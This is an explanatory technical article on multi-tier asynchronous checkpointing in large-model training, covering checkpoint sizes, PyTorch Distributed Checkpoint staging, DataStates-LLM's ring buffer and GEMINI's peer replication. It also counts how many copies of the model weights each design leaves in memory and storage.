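# Multi-tier asynchronous checkpointing: how training state moves from GPU memory to remote storage, and how many copies it leaves

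## What does a training checkpoint contain, and why is it kept in several places?

Multi-tier asynchronous checkpointing saves the progress of a large machine-learning training run so that the run loses little work if it crashes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's state at one training step. The software keeps checkpoints on several levels of storage, or tiers, from the memory of the training machines to a remote file system or storage bucket, and does most of the copying while training continues.

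Large training runs need checkpoints because they fail often. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, on up to 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (cited in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery*, 2026), or about one every three hours. A single failed GPU can stop the whole run because the machines exchange results at every step and none can continue without the others. When the run restarts, every machine has to go back to the same saved step.

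A checkpoint also contains the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it or being bound by the developer's restrictions on its use. Each extra copy is another that could be stolen, and it is often kept on a system with its own administrators, software and access rules.

### What the GPUs hold, and what a save must capture

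A language model learns by repeating a short cycle. In the forward pass, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model and measure its error. In the backward pass, they compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the weights.

The best-known optimizer, Adam, uses more than the latest gradient: for each weight it keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. Precision adds a further item. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, so mixed-precision training computes with 16-bit weights. Many updates are too small to register in 16 bits, however, and the optimizer applies them to a separate 32-bit copy. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out what all this costs for each parameter, that is, for each weight:

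| Item in GPU memory | Bytes per parameter | Needed in a checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | yes |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | no |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | yes |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | yes |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | yes |

The weights, gradients and optimizer state together take 16 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients and the activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass), because the next training step produces new ones. Leaving out the gradients reduces the total to 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the weights and 12 for the optimizer state. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tiered design, uses the same figure.

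An exact restart also needs some smaller pieces of state. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's checkpointing system, lists the states of the data loader and random-number generator, the step number and the learning-rate schedule. These are held in CPU memory and take up very little of it. Without the data loader's position, a resumed run could repeat or skip some of its training text.

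The rule predicts the sizes of real checkpoint files closely. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training library DeepSpeed saves 13 GB of 16-bit weights and 82 GB of 32-bit optimizer state for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The rule predicts 14 GB and 84 GB. For the paper's 3B and 13B models, the sizes are within about 5 percent of the prediction. The storage benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons uses similar proportions for a model with a trillion parameters, whose checkpoint is 15 TB, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state.

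Such a checkpoint therefore contains the weights twice, once as the 13 GB set and again as a 32-bit copy that takes up about 27 GB of the 82 GB optimizer state. Either copy is enough to run the model. A security policy that protects the model files but overlooks the optimizer files, because they seem useful only for resuming training, leaves the more precise copy exposed.

Fourteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and some systems save less. *Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an in-memory checkpointing system from Rice University and Amazon, unrelated to Google's models of the same name. For a model of 100 billion parameters, it reports a checkpoint of 9.4 GB on each of 128 GPUs, or 12 bytes per parameter. That is the size one would expect if the system drops the 16-bit weights and regenerates them by rounding the 32-bit ones, so that the checkpoint holds the weights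 only once. The run on Lablup's cluster, which trained a model of 102 billion parameters, wrote 1,295 GB per save, or 12.7 bytes per parameter.

The optimizer state has been shrinking too. DeepSeek kept both running averages in 16 bits and only the master copy of the weights in 32, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *M+Adam* (2026) counts 8 bytes per parameter for that arrangement, and a separate 16-bit working copy would bring it to 10. Muon, a newer optimizer, reaches about the same total by keeping one running average instead of Adam's two. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that open pre-training recipes have largely converged on Muon for the matrix-shaped weights. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) takes these to be 99 percent of the parameters. A trillion-parameter checkpoint would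 then be nearer 10 TB than 14, though the part a thief needs would still take 2 bytes per parameter.

### Which machine holds which part

No single GPU can hold a large model's training state, so the training software splits it across many GPUs. How it is split determines what an intruder on one machine would find. Maurya and colleagues' 7B run, for example, used two machines with four GPUs each. Pipeline parallelism put the first half of the model's layers on one machine and the second half on the other. Tensor parallelism then split the matrices within each layer into four pieces, one per GPU. Each GPU held a shard of roughly 12 GB, and each machine held half of the weights, which can't be used as a model without the other half.

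Data parallelism instead adds whole replicas of the model and trains each on different text. Two more machines would give the 7B run a second replica, and so a second full set of weights in GPU memory. Plain data parallelism also duplicates the optimizer state, and Rajbhandari and colleagues devised ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) to remove the duplication. ZeRO's first stage divides the optimizer state among the replicas. The four machines would then hold two full sets of 16-bit weights, each spread over two machines, and a single 32-bit set spread over all four. The second stage also divides the gradients, which does not change the number of sets of weights. The third stage divides the 16-bit weights too, as does PyTorch's similar scheme, FSDP. With all three stages on, the 16 TB that a trillion-parameter model needs in GPU memory is spread over 1,024 GPUs, at 16 GB each.

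In the third stage, each GPU stores only a small part of each layer, so it has to fetch the missing weights from the other GPUs before it can compute that layer. An intruder who reads the shards stored on one machine therefore gets a small fraction of the model, but one who could monitor that machine's GPU memory through a full training step might collect all of it, unless tensor or pipeline parallelism also divides the model.

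Replicas do not enlarge the checkpoint. Lockwood (2025) points out in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* that they are identical after every step, so the software has to write only one of them. A run with 50 replicas in GPU memory still needs to send only one full copy to remote storage per save.

### What a failure costs

Until a few years ago, most large runs sent that copy only to remote storage. Wang and colleagues calculated the time lost to this practice. In their analysis, t_ckpt is the time a save takes to finish, f is the number of saves per unit of time (so 1/f is the interval between them), and t_rtvl is the time needed to fetch a checkpoint after a failure.

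Suppose a save captures the state of the run at noon. The copy becomes usable only when the save finishes, t_ckpt later. If the run fails just after that, it goes back to noon and loses t_ckpt of work. The next save starts at noon plus 1/f and is itself unusable for another t_ckpt, so a failure just before it finishes also sends the run back to noon, with a loss of t_ckpt + 1/f. If failures are equally likely at every moment between those two, the average loss lies halfway. Fetching the checkpoint then adds its own delay:

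T = t_ckpt + 1/(2f) + t_rtvl

Their example is MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. One save takes 42 minutes over a 20 Gbps link to remote storage. Each save must finish before the next can start, so the interval between saves is at least 42 minutes. If fetching a checkpoint takes as long as saving it, the average waste per failure is 42 + 21 + 42 = 105 minutes, the figure they report. Saving this often keeps the link busy all the time. The developers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, saved every three hours. At that interval, the average waste for MT-NLG would be 42 + 90 + 42 = 174 minutes.

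This was the remote-only practice of 2023. Storage has become much faster since, but Lablup's records from late 2025 show that faster storage alone helps little. Saves took about 18 seconds, but the run saved only every 2.23 hours in the main phase of training, and loading the checkpoint and the training data after a restart took 33 minutes on average. The formula therefore still gives a loss of about 100 minutes per failure. Over 23 abnormal stops, the run lost 0.98 hours of work on average, or about 92 minutes with loading included. This is slightly less than the formula gives, partly because operators ended some of the runs soon after a save, so the stops were not evenly spread.

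The formula leaves out the time each save pauses training, so on its own it implies that saving as often as possible is best. An older rule, named after Young and Daly, balances that pause against the work lost in a failure. It gives the best interval between saves as √(2δM), where δ is the pause per save and M is the mean time between failures. For Lablup's cluster, where δ is 18 seconds and M is 56.2 hours, the rule gives 45 minutes, a third of the interval in use.

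Bigger clusters fail more often, so they need to save checkpoints more often. MLCommons aims for about 20 saves between failures, which means saving every 9.3 minutes with 16,000 accelerators and every 1.5 minutes with 100,000. If training stops during each save and saving can take up at most 5 percent of the time, a trillion-parameter run on 100,000 accelerators has under 5 seconds to write a 15 TB checkpoint.

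### The tiers

Checkpoints can be saved faster to storage nearer the GPU. On Polaris, the supercomputer that Maurya and colleagues used, each GPU can copy 25 GB per second into its machine's host memory (ordinary CPU memory), so a machine with four GPUs can copy 100 GB per second. The shared file system can take in at most 650 GB per second, and if all 560 machines wrote to it at once, each would get a little over 1 GB per second. Host memory is also usually large enough to hold a checkpoint. Lablup's machines, for example, each have 2 TiB of host memory and 1.5 TB of GPU memory.

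The trouble with near storage is that it tends to fail along with the thing it protects. Han and colleagues sort failures by what they destroy, and the sorting explains why designers use several tiers. Here it is with local drives added:

| Tier | After a software crash | After the loss of a machine | After the loss of a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory of the same machine | usable | lost | lost |
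| Memory of another machine (a peer) | usable | usable | usable only if the peer is in another rack |
| Local drive | usable | out of reach | out of reach |
| Remote file system or bucket | usable | usable | usable |

How much the lower rows matter depends on how often whole machines fail, and the sources disagree about that. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, cites Meta's finding that only 5 percent of failures in one Llama run took out a whole machine, and concludes that local copies usually survive. Han and colleagues call node failures the dominant kind of hardware incident. Much of the disagreement seems to come from their definition, which counts a broken GPU as a node failure and treats everything in that machine's memory as lost. Yet a machine with one bad GPU may still have power and an intact shard in its host memory. This distinction hardly matters for recovery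 if the operator is going to replace the machine anyway, but it does matter for counting copies.

Software can save a checkpoint to these tiers synchronously or asynchronously. In synchronous saving, training stops until the checkpoint reaches its destination. In asynchronous saving, the software first copies the state from GPU memory to host memory, a step called staging, then writes it onward in the background while training resumes. Some designs, such as DataStates-LLM, also overlap staging with training. Asynchronous saving keeps a second copy of the state in host memory at least until the background write finishes.

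Operators seem to save often to the fast tiers and copy only some of those checkpoints to shared storage. In one run that Lockwood examined, of about 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and took 3.6 minutes to arrive. (Lockwood infers model size from checkpoint size at 14 bytes per parameter, so the model would be larger if its optimizer state were smaller.) Lockwood's later survey, *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, covers 931 jobs on 22 clusters and reports a median of 10 minutes between arrivals. The number of GPUs explained only 2 percent of the variation in that interval, and users appeared to choose it more or less arbitrarily. VAST's systems record only what arrives at shared storage, so the more frequent local saves are Lockwood's inference. The inference is plausible because local copies are rarely lost,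 by Meta's figures.

### How to count the copies

A full copy is any set of shards from which all the weights can be rebuilt, whether the set sits in one bucket or across 60 machines. Anything less is a partial copy. The count should include the number of machines, because breaking into 60 machines is harder than using a single stolen storage password. A checkpoint that holds the weights in both 16 and 32 bits counts as one full copy, even though either version is enough to rebuild them. A checkpoint is only a partial copy until its last shard arrives. The weights in use in GPU memory are counted separately because they are there whether or not a checkpoint is saved.

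A version is the checkpoint of one training step, and replicas are copies of the same shard of that checkpoint kept in different places. The number of full copies in a tier is the number of versions times the number of replicas of each, so a tier that keeps two replicas of each of the last two versions holds four full copies.

Residence time is how long a checkpoint version stays in a tier before something overwrites or deletes it. It can extend long after the software has finished with that version. On Lablup's cluster, each machine allocates a staging buffer when training starts and reuses it for every save. Unless a program clears the buffer, a shard that took seconds to write to the next tier stays in memory until the next save, more than two hours later.

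The same buffers were larger than the data saved in them, so dividing reserved memory by shard size could overcount the checkpoint versions present. Forty-eight of the machines reserved about 48 GB each and wrote about 26 GB per save, while the other twelve reserved 9 GB and wrote 2 GB. Maurya and colleagues likewise reserved 80 GB per machine for four shards of 10 to 15 GB each.

Checkpoints accumulate in remote storage. Over 55 days, Lablup detected 523 saves, and the data on the shared storage system grew by about 510 TB, mostly from checkpoints. If checkpoints made up all of that growth, the system held nearly 400 full copies of the model by the end, each from a different step.

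## How is a checkpoint copied out of GPU memory while training continues?

The optimizer changes the weights at every step, often every few seconds, but writing a checkpoint to storage can take minutes. If the software wrote straight from GPU memory during training, it would save some weights from one step and some from a later one, and the run could not restart exactly from that checkpoint. Asynchronous saving avoids this by writing from the staged copy in host memory, which training can't alter. Designs differ in how long training waits for the copy and how long the copy then stays in host memory.

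### An asynchronous save in PyTorch

PyTorch is a widely used open-source library for training models, and Distributed Checkpoint is the part of it that saves and loads large ones. It runs in every training process at once. There is usually one process per GPU, and each has a number, its rank, by which engineers also refer to the process itself. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the library's reference documentation, which its developers last updated in July 2026, describes an asynchronous save as staging followed by an ordinary save of the staged copy. In order, the steps are:

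1. **Staging.** Each rank copies its part of the training state from GPU memory to host memory.
2. **Planning.** Each rank lists the tensors (arrays of numbers) that it holds. One rank, the coordinator, collects the lists, removes duplicates, checks that the pieces fit together and tells every rank what to write.
3. **Serialization and writing.** Each rank turns its data into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization, and writes them to one or more files.
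4. **Final metadata.** When all the ranks have finished, the coordinator writes a small file that records which tensor is where. This marks the checkpoint as complete.

In the basic version, training stops only for the first step. The other three run in the background, but planning and the final step require machines to exchange messages. Training also sends messages, and if training and checkpointing used the same channel, each could wait forever for the other. PyTorch therefore gave checkpointing messages a separate channel when it introduced asynchronous saving.

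Staging comes before planning, so each rank copies everything it has been given to save, including pieces that the coordinator will later drop as duplicates. If a run has three replicas of the model and every rank takes part in the save, host memory receives three full copies of the weights, but only one goes on to storage. For an older form of sharding with replicas, PyTorch users are supposed to call the save from only one group of ranks, which would leave one staged copy.

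If a save fails before its last step, which writes the metadata, PyTorch treats the checkpoint as unfinished, but the files left behind may already contain most or all of the weights. Someone could probably still read them using the metadata file from an earlier checkpoint, since the layout seldom changes between saves.

Other software can replace the staging and writing steps with its own. Amazon's managed checkpointing service builds on this interface. ByteCheckpoint, a separate system, also stages shards in host memory.

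### The pause and the slowdown after it

IBM Research tested PyTorch's asynchronous saving in 2024. According to PyTorch, asynchronous saving cut the pause in training for a 7-billion-parameter model from 148.8 seconds per save to 6.3 seconds. The write to disk was no faster, but training continued while it ran. For models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, staging, which copies the checkpoint from GPU to CPU memory, took 6 to 14 seconds.

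The pause has since become much shorter. Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues (2025), in *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention*, measured a pause of 0.78 seconds when training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,856 H200 GPUs. The pause was one-eighth as long as IBM's even though the model was ten times larger, probably in large part because the checkpoint was split among so many GPUs that each copied only a small shard.

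But training also ran slowly for about 437 seconds after each pause, until the background work finished. Throughput fell from around 700 tokens per second to 315 at its lowest. If it had stayed that low throughout, each save would have lost as much training as a 240-second stop. The actual loss was smaller, but still far more than 0.78 seconds. An operator who uses the Young–Daly rule to choose a checkpoint interval should therefore include both the pause and the slowdown in δ, the time lost to each save.

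Wright and colleagues traced the slowdown to two causes. One is Python's global interpreter lock, or GIL, which lets only one thread in a process run Python code at a time. GPUs do the arithmetic of training, but a Python thread has to keep sending them work. shayon.dev's *Understanding how GIL Affects Checkpoint Performance in PyTorch Training* (2026) explains that when a checkpointing thread in the same process also needs the lock, the training thread has to wait, and the GPU sits idle if it finishes its queued work in the meantime.

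Running the background work in a separate process solves this problem, because that process has its own Python interpreter and lock. PyTorch starts the process at the first save and reuses it for later ones. The training process passes it the staged tensors through shared memory, which avoids a second copy but gives another process access to the weights.

The other cause is planning, which takes a long time because it involves gathering lists from 1,856 ranks and sending back instructions. The plan is nearly always the same, because a training run saves the same tensors in the same places every time. Plan caching keeps the first plan, and later saves send only the parts that have changed.

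With both remedies, the background work took about 67 seconds instead of 436. Throughput still fell to 372 tokens per second during that work, not much better than the earlier 315, so nearly all of the gain came from a shorter slowdown. By the same estimate as before, a save now delayed training by at most about 31 seconds. The first save remained slow because it had to start the process and make the plan. Wright and colleagues report the two changes together, so we can't tell from their figures how much each contributed.

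The shayon.dev benchmark does test the separate process by itself, though on a single H100 GPU and a model of 1.3 billion parameters. It saved a 7.52 GB checkpoint every five steps:

| Method | Average step | Average staging time |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints | 108 ms | none |
| Synchronous save | 1,878 ms | not separate |
| Background thread | 591 ms | 2,390 ms |
| Background process | 307 ms | 869 ms |
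| Background process with pinned memory | 280 ms | 530 ms |

shayon.dev attributes the improvement from thread to process to the lock, but the measurements support this only weakly. Staging was about 1.5 seconds shorter with the process, which comes to 300 ms per step when spread over five steps. That is roughly the whole difference between the two averages. The ordinary steps between saves took about 162 ms with a thread and 159 ms with a process and pinned memory, against 108 ms without checkpoints. So on this machine some other cost, perhaps competition for CPU cores, slowed training about equally in both cases. The lock may well matter more at the scale of Wright and colleagues' run, where the background work lasts minutes.

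Neither remedy is on by default. An ordinary call still uses a thread and makes a new plan each time, so a team that saves asynchronously may not get the later figures.

### Pinned buffers and the DefaultStager

The operating system can normally move a program's memory or swap it to disk, so a GPU can't safely copy into it directly, and the data has to go through an intermediate buffer. Pinned memory stays in place, so the GPU can write to it without help from the CPU. In the shayon.dev benchmark, pinning cut the average staging time from 869 to 530 ms.

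Pinning memory is itself slow, so programs generally pin a buffer once and keep it. The buffer then takes up as much memory between saves as during them, which Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues describe as the main drawback in *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint (DCP)*, PyTorch's official guide to the feature. They also point out that pinned memory can be scarce.

Training stops while the main training thread makes the copy, even if the copy is fast. PyTorch 2.9 introduced DefaultStager, which moves the copy to a background thread. The copy can run during the next forward and backward passes because they do not change the weights or the optimizer state. It has to finish before the optimizer updates both at the end of the step.

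With a DefaultStager, a save after step 100 goes like this:

1. The optimizer finishes step 100, and the training program requests a save.
2. Step 101 begins at once. Its forward and backward passes run while the background thread copies the state of step 100 to host memory.
3. Before the optimizer updates the weights for step 101, the program checks that the copy has finished, and waits if it has not.
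4. The optimizer runs. Planning and writing continue from host memory.

The training program itself must make the check in the third step. Pasqualin and colleagues mark that line as critical in their example, because without it the optimizer could change weights that the thread has not yet copied. The checkpoint would then mix state from two training steps, and might still load without an error.

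DefaultStager has four options: pinned memory, shared memory, background staging and copies that do not block the CPU. All four are on by default when a programmer creates the stager explicitly. But an ordinary asynchronous save call doesn't supply a stager, so PyTorch creates one with all four off. Training therefore still stops while PyTorch copies the checkpoint to unpinned memory, as in the 2024 version.

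### DataStates-LLM

Maurya and colleagues built the first version of DataStates-LLM, published in 2024, around the same quiet period in the training cycle. They started from the view that earlier asynchronous systems did not suit large language models.

One such system, CheckFreq (2021), copies a piece of state to host memory and writes it to storage in the background, but it has to finish writing one piece before it can copy the next. This works well when a GPU holds the whole state as one piece. In a large run, a GPU might hold one piece for each of several layers and another for the optimizer state. Training then waits for every copy and for every write except the last, which overlaps with the next step. Maurya and colleagues say this can be slower than a synchronous save.

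TorchSnapshot, an earlier tool from PyTorch's developers, first copies all the pieces of a checkpoint to host memory, then writes them in the background with several threads. It also splits large tensors into chunks so that it can write some while copying others. Training must still wait for the copy to host memory, and the chunks produce many small files, which burden a shared file system.

DataStates-LLM lets the next training step start immediately and copies the state during that step's forward and backward passes. If the copies are not finished when the passes end, the optimizer's update waits for them. The copying interferes little with training because a copy engine in the GPU moves the data over the link to host memory, while training messages travel over the links between GPUs and between machines. Writing to storage starts as soon as the first chunks reach host memory and can continue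 during the update.

The software replaces DeepSpeed's standard checkpointing code. An engineer sets only the size of the host buffer for each process and does not have to change the training program.

#### The circular buffer

Each process reserves a fixed amount of pinned memory at the start and uses it as a ring buffer. It writes new tensors after the previous ones. When it reaches the end of the buffer, it returns to the beginning and overwrites tensors that have already been copied to storage.

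Copying to host memory is much faster than writing to storage, so the ring can fill up. The next save then has to wait until some of the older tensors reach storage and free their space. In the 7B run from the first section, each GPU had a shard of about 12 GB and, if the processes shared the machine's 80 GB equally, a buffer of 20 GB. Copying a shard into the buffer took 0.6 seconds and writing it to storage took 3.8. If the run saved every three seconds, the buffer would fill faster than it emptied, and after a few saves the next copy would have to wait for space. Training would wait too, because the optimizer can't run until the copy finishes.

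Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that lazy copying makes training faster and so fills host memory sooner when saves are frequent. They suggest compressing the checkpoint if storage can't keep up. A larger buffer would only delay the point at which training has to wait for space.

#### State providers

The 7B model's checkpoint contains 95 GB of tensors and about 40 MB of other Python objects, such as settings and random-number seeds. PyTorch's standard save function, torch.save, serializes all of this, although the tensors are already plain bytes in memory and could go straight to a file. In Maurya and colleagues' tests, this unnecessary serialization took around 22 percent of the time needed to save a tensor from host memory.

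The 2026 version of DataStates-LLM deals with this through state providers, small pieces of code that each read one kind of data. A provider for tensors points to the bytes where they already are, while a provider for Python objects serializes them first. Each provider supplies its data in chunks, and the part of the system that moves data handles every chunk the same way.

Tensor sizes are known in advance, so DataStates-LLM gives the large tensors fixed positions in the file and writes them first, serializing the small objects in the meantime. It adds those objects after the tensors as they become ready, and puts an index at the end of the file. Other systems tend to serialize the small objects before writing the tensors, because they need the size of everything before they can lay out the file.

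In the 2024 design, the system declares a checkpoint valid, and therefore usable, only after every GPU has confirmed that its shards have reached storage. This step also runs in the background.

### How much faster is it?

Maurya and colleagues tested the 2026 version on Polaris, with up to 64 machines and 256 A100 GPUs. They trained models of 3, 7, 13, 33 and 70 billion parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 machines respectively, and used further replicas of the smaller models to reach 256 GPUs. Every method could use up to 80 GB of host memory per machine and wrote to the shared file system. For one GPU's share of the 7B checkpoint, the steps took:

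| Step | DeepSpeed default | TorchSnapshot | DataStates-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and serialization | 3.9 s | 0.026 s | 0.016 s |
| GPU to host memory | 1.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Host memory to file | 16.1 s | 11.5 s | 3.8 s |

DeepSpeed's default method is synchronous, so training waits for all three steps, about 22 seconds. With TorchSnapshot, it waits for the first two, about 1.3 seconds. With DataStates-LLM, the copy to host memory also runs in the background, so the only unavoidable wait is the first step, 0.016 seconds. The copy to host memory runs at about 20 GB per second, close to the link's limit of 25.

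The paper's main claim is that its method achieves 3 to 4.2 times higher checkpointing throughput and 1.3 to 2.2 times faster training than TorchSnapshot and the authors' earlier version. Throughput here means checkpoint size divided by the time that training is blocked, so a method that works in the background can have a throughput far above the speed at which any data moves. In the detailed results, which cover a wider range, throughput was 2 to 10 times that of DeepSpeed and TorchSnapshot across model sizes, and total run time was 1.3 to 5.7 times shorter across different numbers of replicas.

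Most of these tests saved after every step for 15 steps, which puts as much load on storage as possible. Another test varied the interval between checkpoints over 50 steps of the 7B model. DataStates-LLM took 195 seconds when it saved every second step, while TorchSnapshot took 208 seconds when it saved every tenth.

Few operators save that often to shared storage. At the 10-minute median interval that Lockwood found, DeepSpeed's 22 seconds would take up 3.7 percent of training time and TorchSnapshot's 1.3 seconds about 0.2 percent, not counting any slowdown from background work. Avoiding that 0.2 percent matters little by itself. The stronger reason to use DataStates-LLM is that a run can save every few steps with about the same overhead, and so lose less work when it fails.

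The comparison also predates DefaultStager, which lets PyTorch overlap the copy with the forward and backward passes too. Maurya and colleagues used PyTorch 2.5.1, and DefaultStager arrived in 2.9. A test against DefaultStager would probably show a smaller lead for DataStates-LLM, though DataStates-LLM might keep its advantage in writing files.

### What stays in host memory

A copy in host memory is no longer needed once the data is in storage, but whether it is then freed depends on which code owns the buffer. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.staging* shows both cases in one function. With caching off, the default, every save creates a new copy in host memory. With caching on, the first save creates a pinned copy, which the stager keeps. Each later save overwrites the old values with new ones, and the function does not clear the buffer between saves.

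In the table, "one version" for PyTorch means one full copy for each replica whose ranks take part in the save.

| Method | During a save | Between saves | End of the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary call | one version | no copy in use | PyTorch releases the buffer after the write |
| PyTorch, cached pinned buffer | one version | the whole of the last version | the next save overwrites it |
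| PyTorch, one DefaultStager reused for the run | one version | the whole of the last version | the next save overwrites it, or closing the stager releases it |
| TorchSnapshot | up to one version | apparently no copy in use | apparently released after the write |
| DataStates-LLM | the new version and remains of older ones | the last version and remains of older ones | new data reaches that part of the ring |

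Unlike the other asynchronous methods, CheckFreq might hold only a partial copy of a large run's state in host memory at any moment. This would happen if it frees each piece after writing it, because host memory would then hold no more than the piece in transit for each GPU. DeepSpeed's default save also passes data through host memory, but the data doesn't need to stay there once the write has finished.

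An ordinary PyTorch call keeps the staged copy for about as long as the background work takes. That was 67 seconds in Wright and colleagues' faster configuration, so a run that saved every 10 minutes would hold a copy about 11 percent of the time. Caching the buffer shortens the pause in training, but it keeps an extra copy of the weights on the training machines from the first save until the job ends or the program discards the stager.

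Overlapping saves add more copies, because each unfinished save with its own buffer holds another version of the training state. Pasqualin and colleagues advise allowing only one save at a time because of the memory this takes. With a cached buffer, the limit also prevents a second save from overwriting data that the first is still writing.

A program that creates its own DefaultStager is responsible for closing it, which clears its stored buffers, because PyTorch automatically closes only the stagers it creates itself. The example in the official guide creates a new DefaultStager for every save and closes none of them. In a program that copies this example, the old buffers stay in memory until Python happens to free them, so memory may hold more than one version of the checkpoint for a while.

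DataStates-LLM can retain the most checkpoint data. In the 7B run, a 20 GB buffer had room for the latest 12 GB shard and 8 GB of the previous one, so the two machines together could hold one full checkpoint and about two thirds of the one before. With more replicas, each GPU saves a smaller share of the same checkpoint, and the ring buffer takes longer to wrap around and overwrite old data. Maurya and colleagues report that each GPU's share of the 13B model's checkpoint fell from 10.4 GB to 650 MB when they went from one replica to 16. The total stayed at about 166 GB, so, unlike in PyTorch, extra replicas do not produce extra staged copies of the same version.

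However, they leave room for more versions. A 20 GB buffer could hold 30 shards of 650 MB. If the software fills the ring in strict rotation and does not erase data after writing it, the 64 machines together would hold up to 30 full copies of the model, each from a different step. At one save every 10 minutes, that is five hours of training history. An engineer could avoid keeping most of these copies by choosing a smaller buffer, but the setting exists to prevent stalls, and there is no performance reason to reduce it.

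The operating system can keep another copy. When a program writes a file in the usual way, Linux holds the data in a part of host memory called the page cache, which uses spare memory, and may leave it there after the write is complete. DataStates-LLM bypasses the page cache for speed, so its writes should not add this copy. PyTorch's standard file writer uses ordinary file operations, so a shard may remain in the page cache after PyTorch releases its own buffer.

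## How do machines in the cluster hold recovery copies for one another?

If a machine fails, the staged copy in its host memory is lost, and the run has to resume from the last checkpoint in remote storage. Peer replication avoids this by keeping a second copy of each shard in another machine's memory.

In GEMINI, a 2023 system from Rice University and Amazon, machines hold recovery copies for one another in memory. Wang and colleagues wanted to save after every training step and recover from these copies after almost any failure, with remote storage as the fallback. Their main tests trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 Amazon machines with eight A100 GPUs each. ZeRO's third stage split the training state over all 128 GPUs, so together they held only one full set of weights in GPU memory.

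### Which machine keeps whose shard

Suppose N machines train a model and GEMINI keeps m replicas of each machine's shard. One replica always stays in the machine's own host memory, which saves network traffic and speeds up recovery from software crashes. The other m − 1 replicas go to other machines, and their placement affects how many failures the run can survive.

In group placement, GEMINI divides the machines into groups of m, where m is the number of replicas, and each machine sends its shard to every other machine in its group. With four machines and two replicas, machines 1 and 2 hold each other's shards, and so do machines 3 and 4. In ring placement, each machine sends its shard to the next m − 1 machines around a ring. With the same four machines and two replicas, 1 sends to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. A later system, *ElasWave* (2025), uses this kind of ring for optimizer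 shards.

The two placements use the same amount of memory and network traffic, but group placement survives more failures. If two of the four machines fail at once, they can be any of six pairs. Group placement loses a shard for two of those pairs (1 and 2, or 3 and 4), while ring placement loses a shard for the four pairs that are neighbours.

Equal groups are possible only if N is divisible by m. Otherwise GEMINI uses mixed placement, which puts most machines into groups and the remainder into one small ring. With five machines and two replicas, it forms one pair and a ring of three, and four of the ten possible two-machine failures destroy both copies of a shard. A different placement could reduce that to three, but one machine would have to receive shards from two others, so saving would take longer. Wang and colleagues prove that when m machines fail together, mixed placement falls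 short of the best possible recovery probability by at most (2m − 3)/C(N, m), where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m machines out of N.

### How likely the copies are to survive

With fewer than m simultaneous failures, at least one replica of every shard survives. With k failures, where k is at least m, the probability that group placement can still recover from host memory is

Pr ≥ 1 − N·C(N−m, k−m) / (m·C(N, k))

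or zero if the right-hand side is negative. There are N/m groups, and a run loses a shard only if some group fails completely. For any one group, C(N−m, k−m) of the possible sets of k failed machines include the whole group. Multiplying by the number of groups gives the number of fatal sets, and dividing by C(N, k), the number of all possible sets, gives the probability of losing a shard.

With 16 machines and two replicas there are eight pairs. For two failures:

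- C(16, 2) = 120 sets of two machines are possible.
- Eight of them are complete pairs, or 6.7 percent.
- Recovery from host memory therefore works in 93.3 percent of cases.

For three failures:

- C(16, 3) = 560 sets of three are possible.
- A fatal set contains one of the eight pairs and any one of the 14 other machines, so there are 8 × 14 = 112 of them, or 20 percent.
- Recovery works in 80.0 percent of cases.

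A ring of 16 would survive only 352 of those 560 sets, or 62.9 percent. The formula is exact when k is below 2m. When k is 2m or more, it counts some fatal sets twice, so the true probability of survival is a little higher. With four failures, for example, the formula gives 60.0 percent, while the exact figure is 61.5 percent.

For a given number of failures, a bigger cluster is less likely to lose both copies of a machine's state. Once one machine has failed, only one of the others is its partner, so the chance that a second random failure hits the partner is 1/15 in a cluster of 16 and 1/999 in a cluster of 1,000. Bigger clusters also have more failures, but losing both copies should still be rare. Wang and colleagues cite a run in which 1.5 percent of machines failed each day, which would mean 15 failures a day among 1,000 machines. If these were independent and each replacement took 12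 minutes, a machine and its partner would be down together about once in 18 months.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that machines fail independently, which is not always true. GEMINI's algorithm puts consecutively numbered machines in the same group. If the machines are numbered rack by rack, partners will often share a rack, and a power or switch failure could take out both. An operator can avoid this by numbering the machines differently. Han and colleagues' design places copies based on which machines are likely to fail together.

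More replicas would help too, but they would require more memory and traffic. Erasure coding, which stores parity data in place of whole replicas, would need less memory, but Wang and colleagues rejected it because it takes too much computation and host memory was plentiful.

### How a shard travels to another machine

The network between GPU machines is much faster than the link to remote storage. In the 2023 test, each machine could send 400 Gbps to its peers, while all 16 together could send only 20 Gbps to storage. But training also uses the faster network, and checkpoint traffic sent at the same time as training traffic would slow training down.

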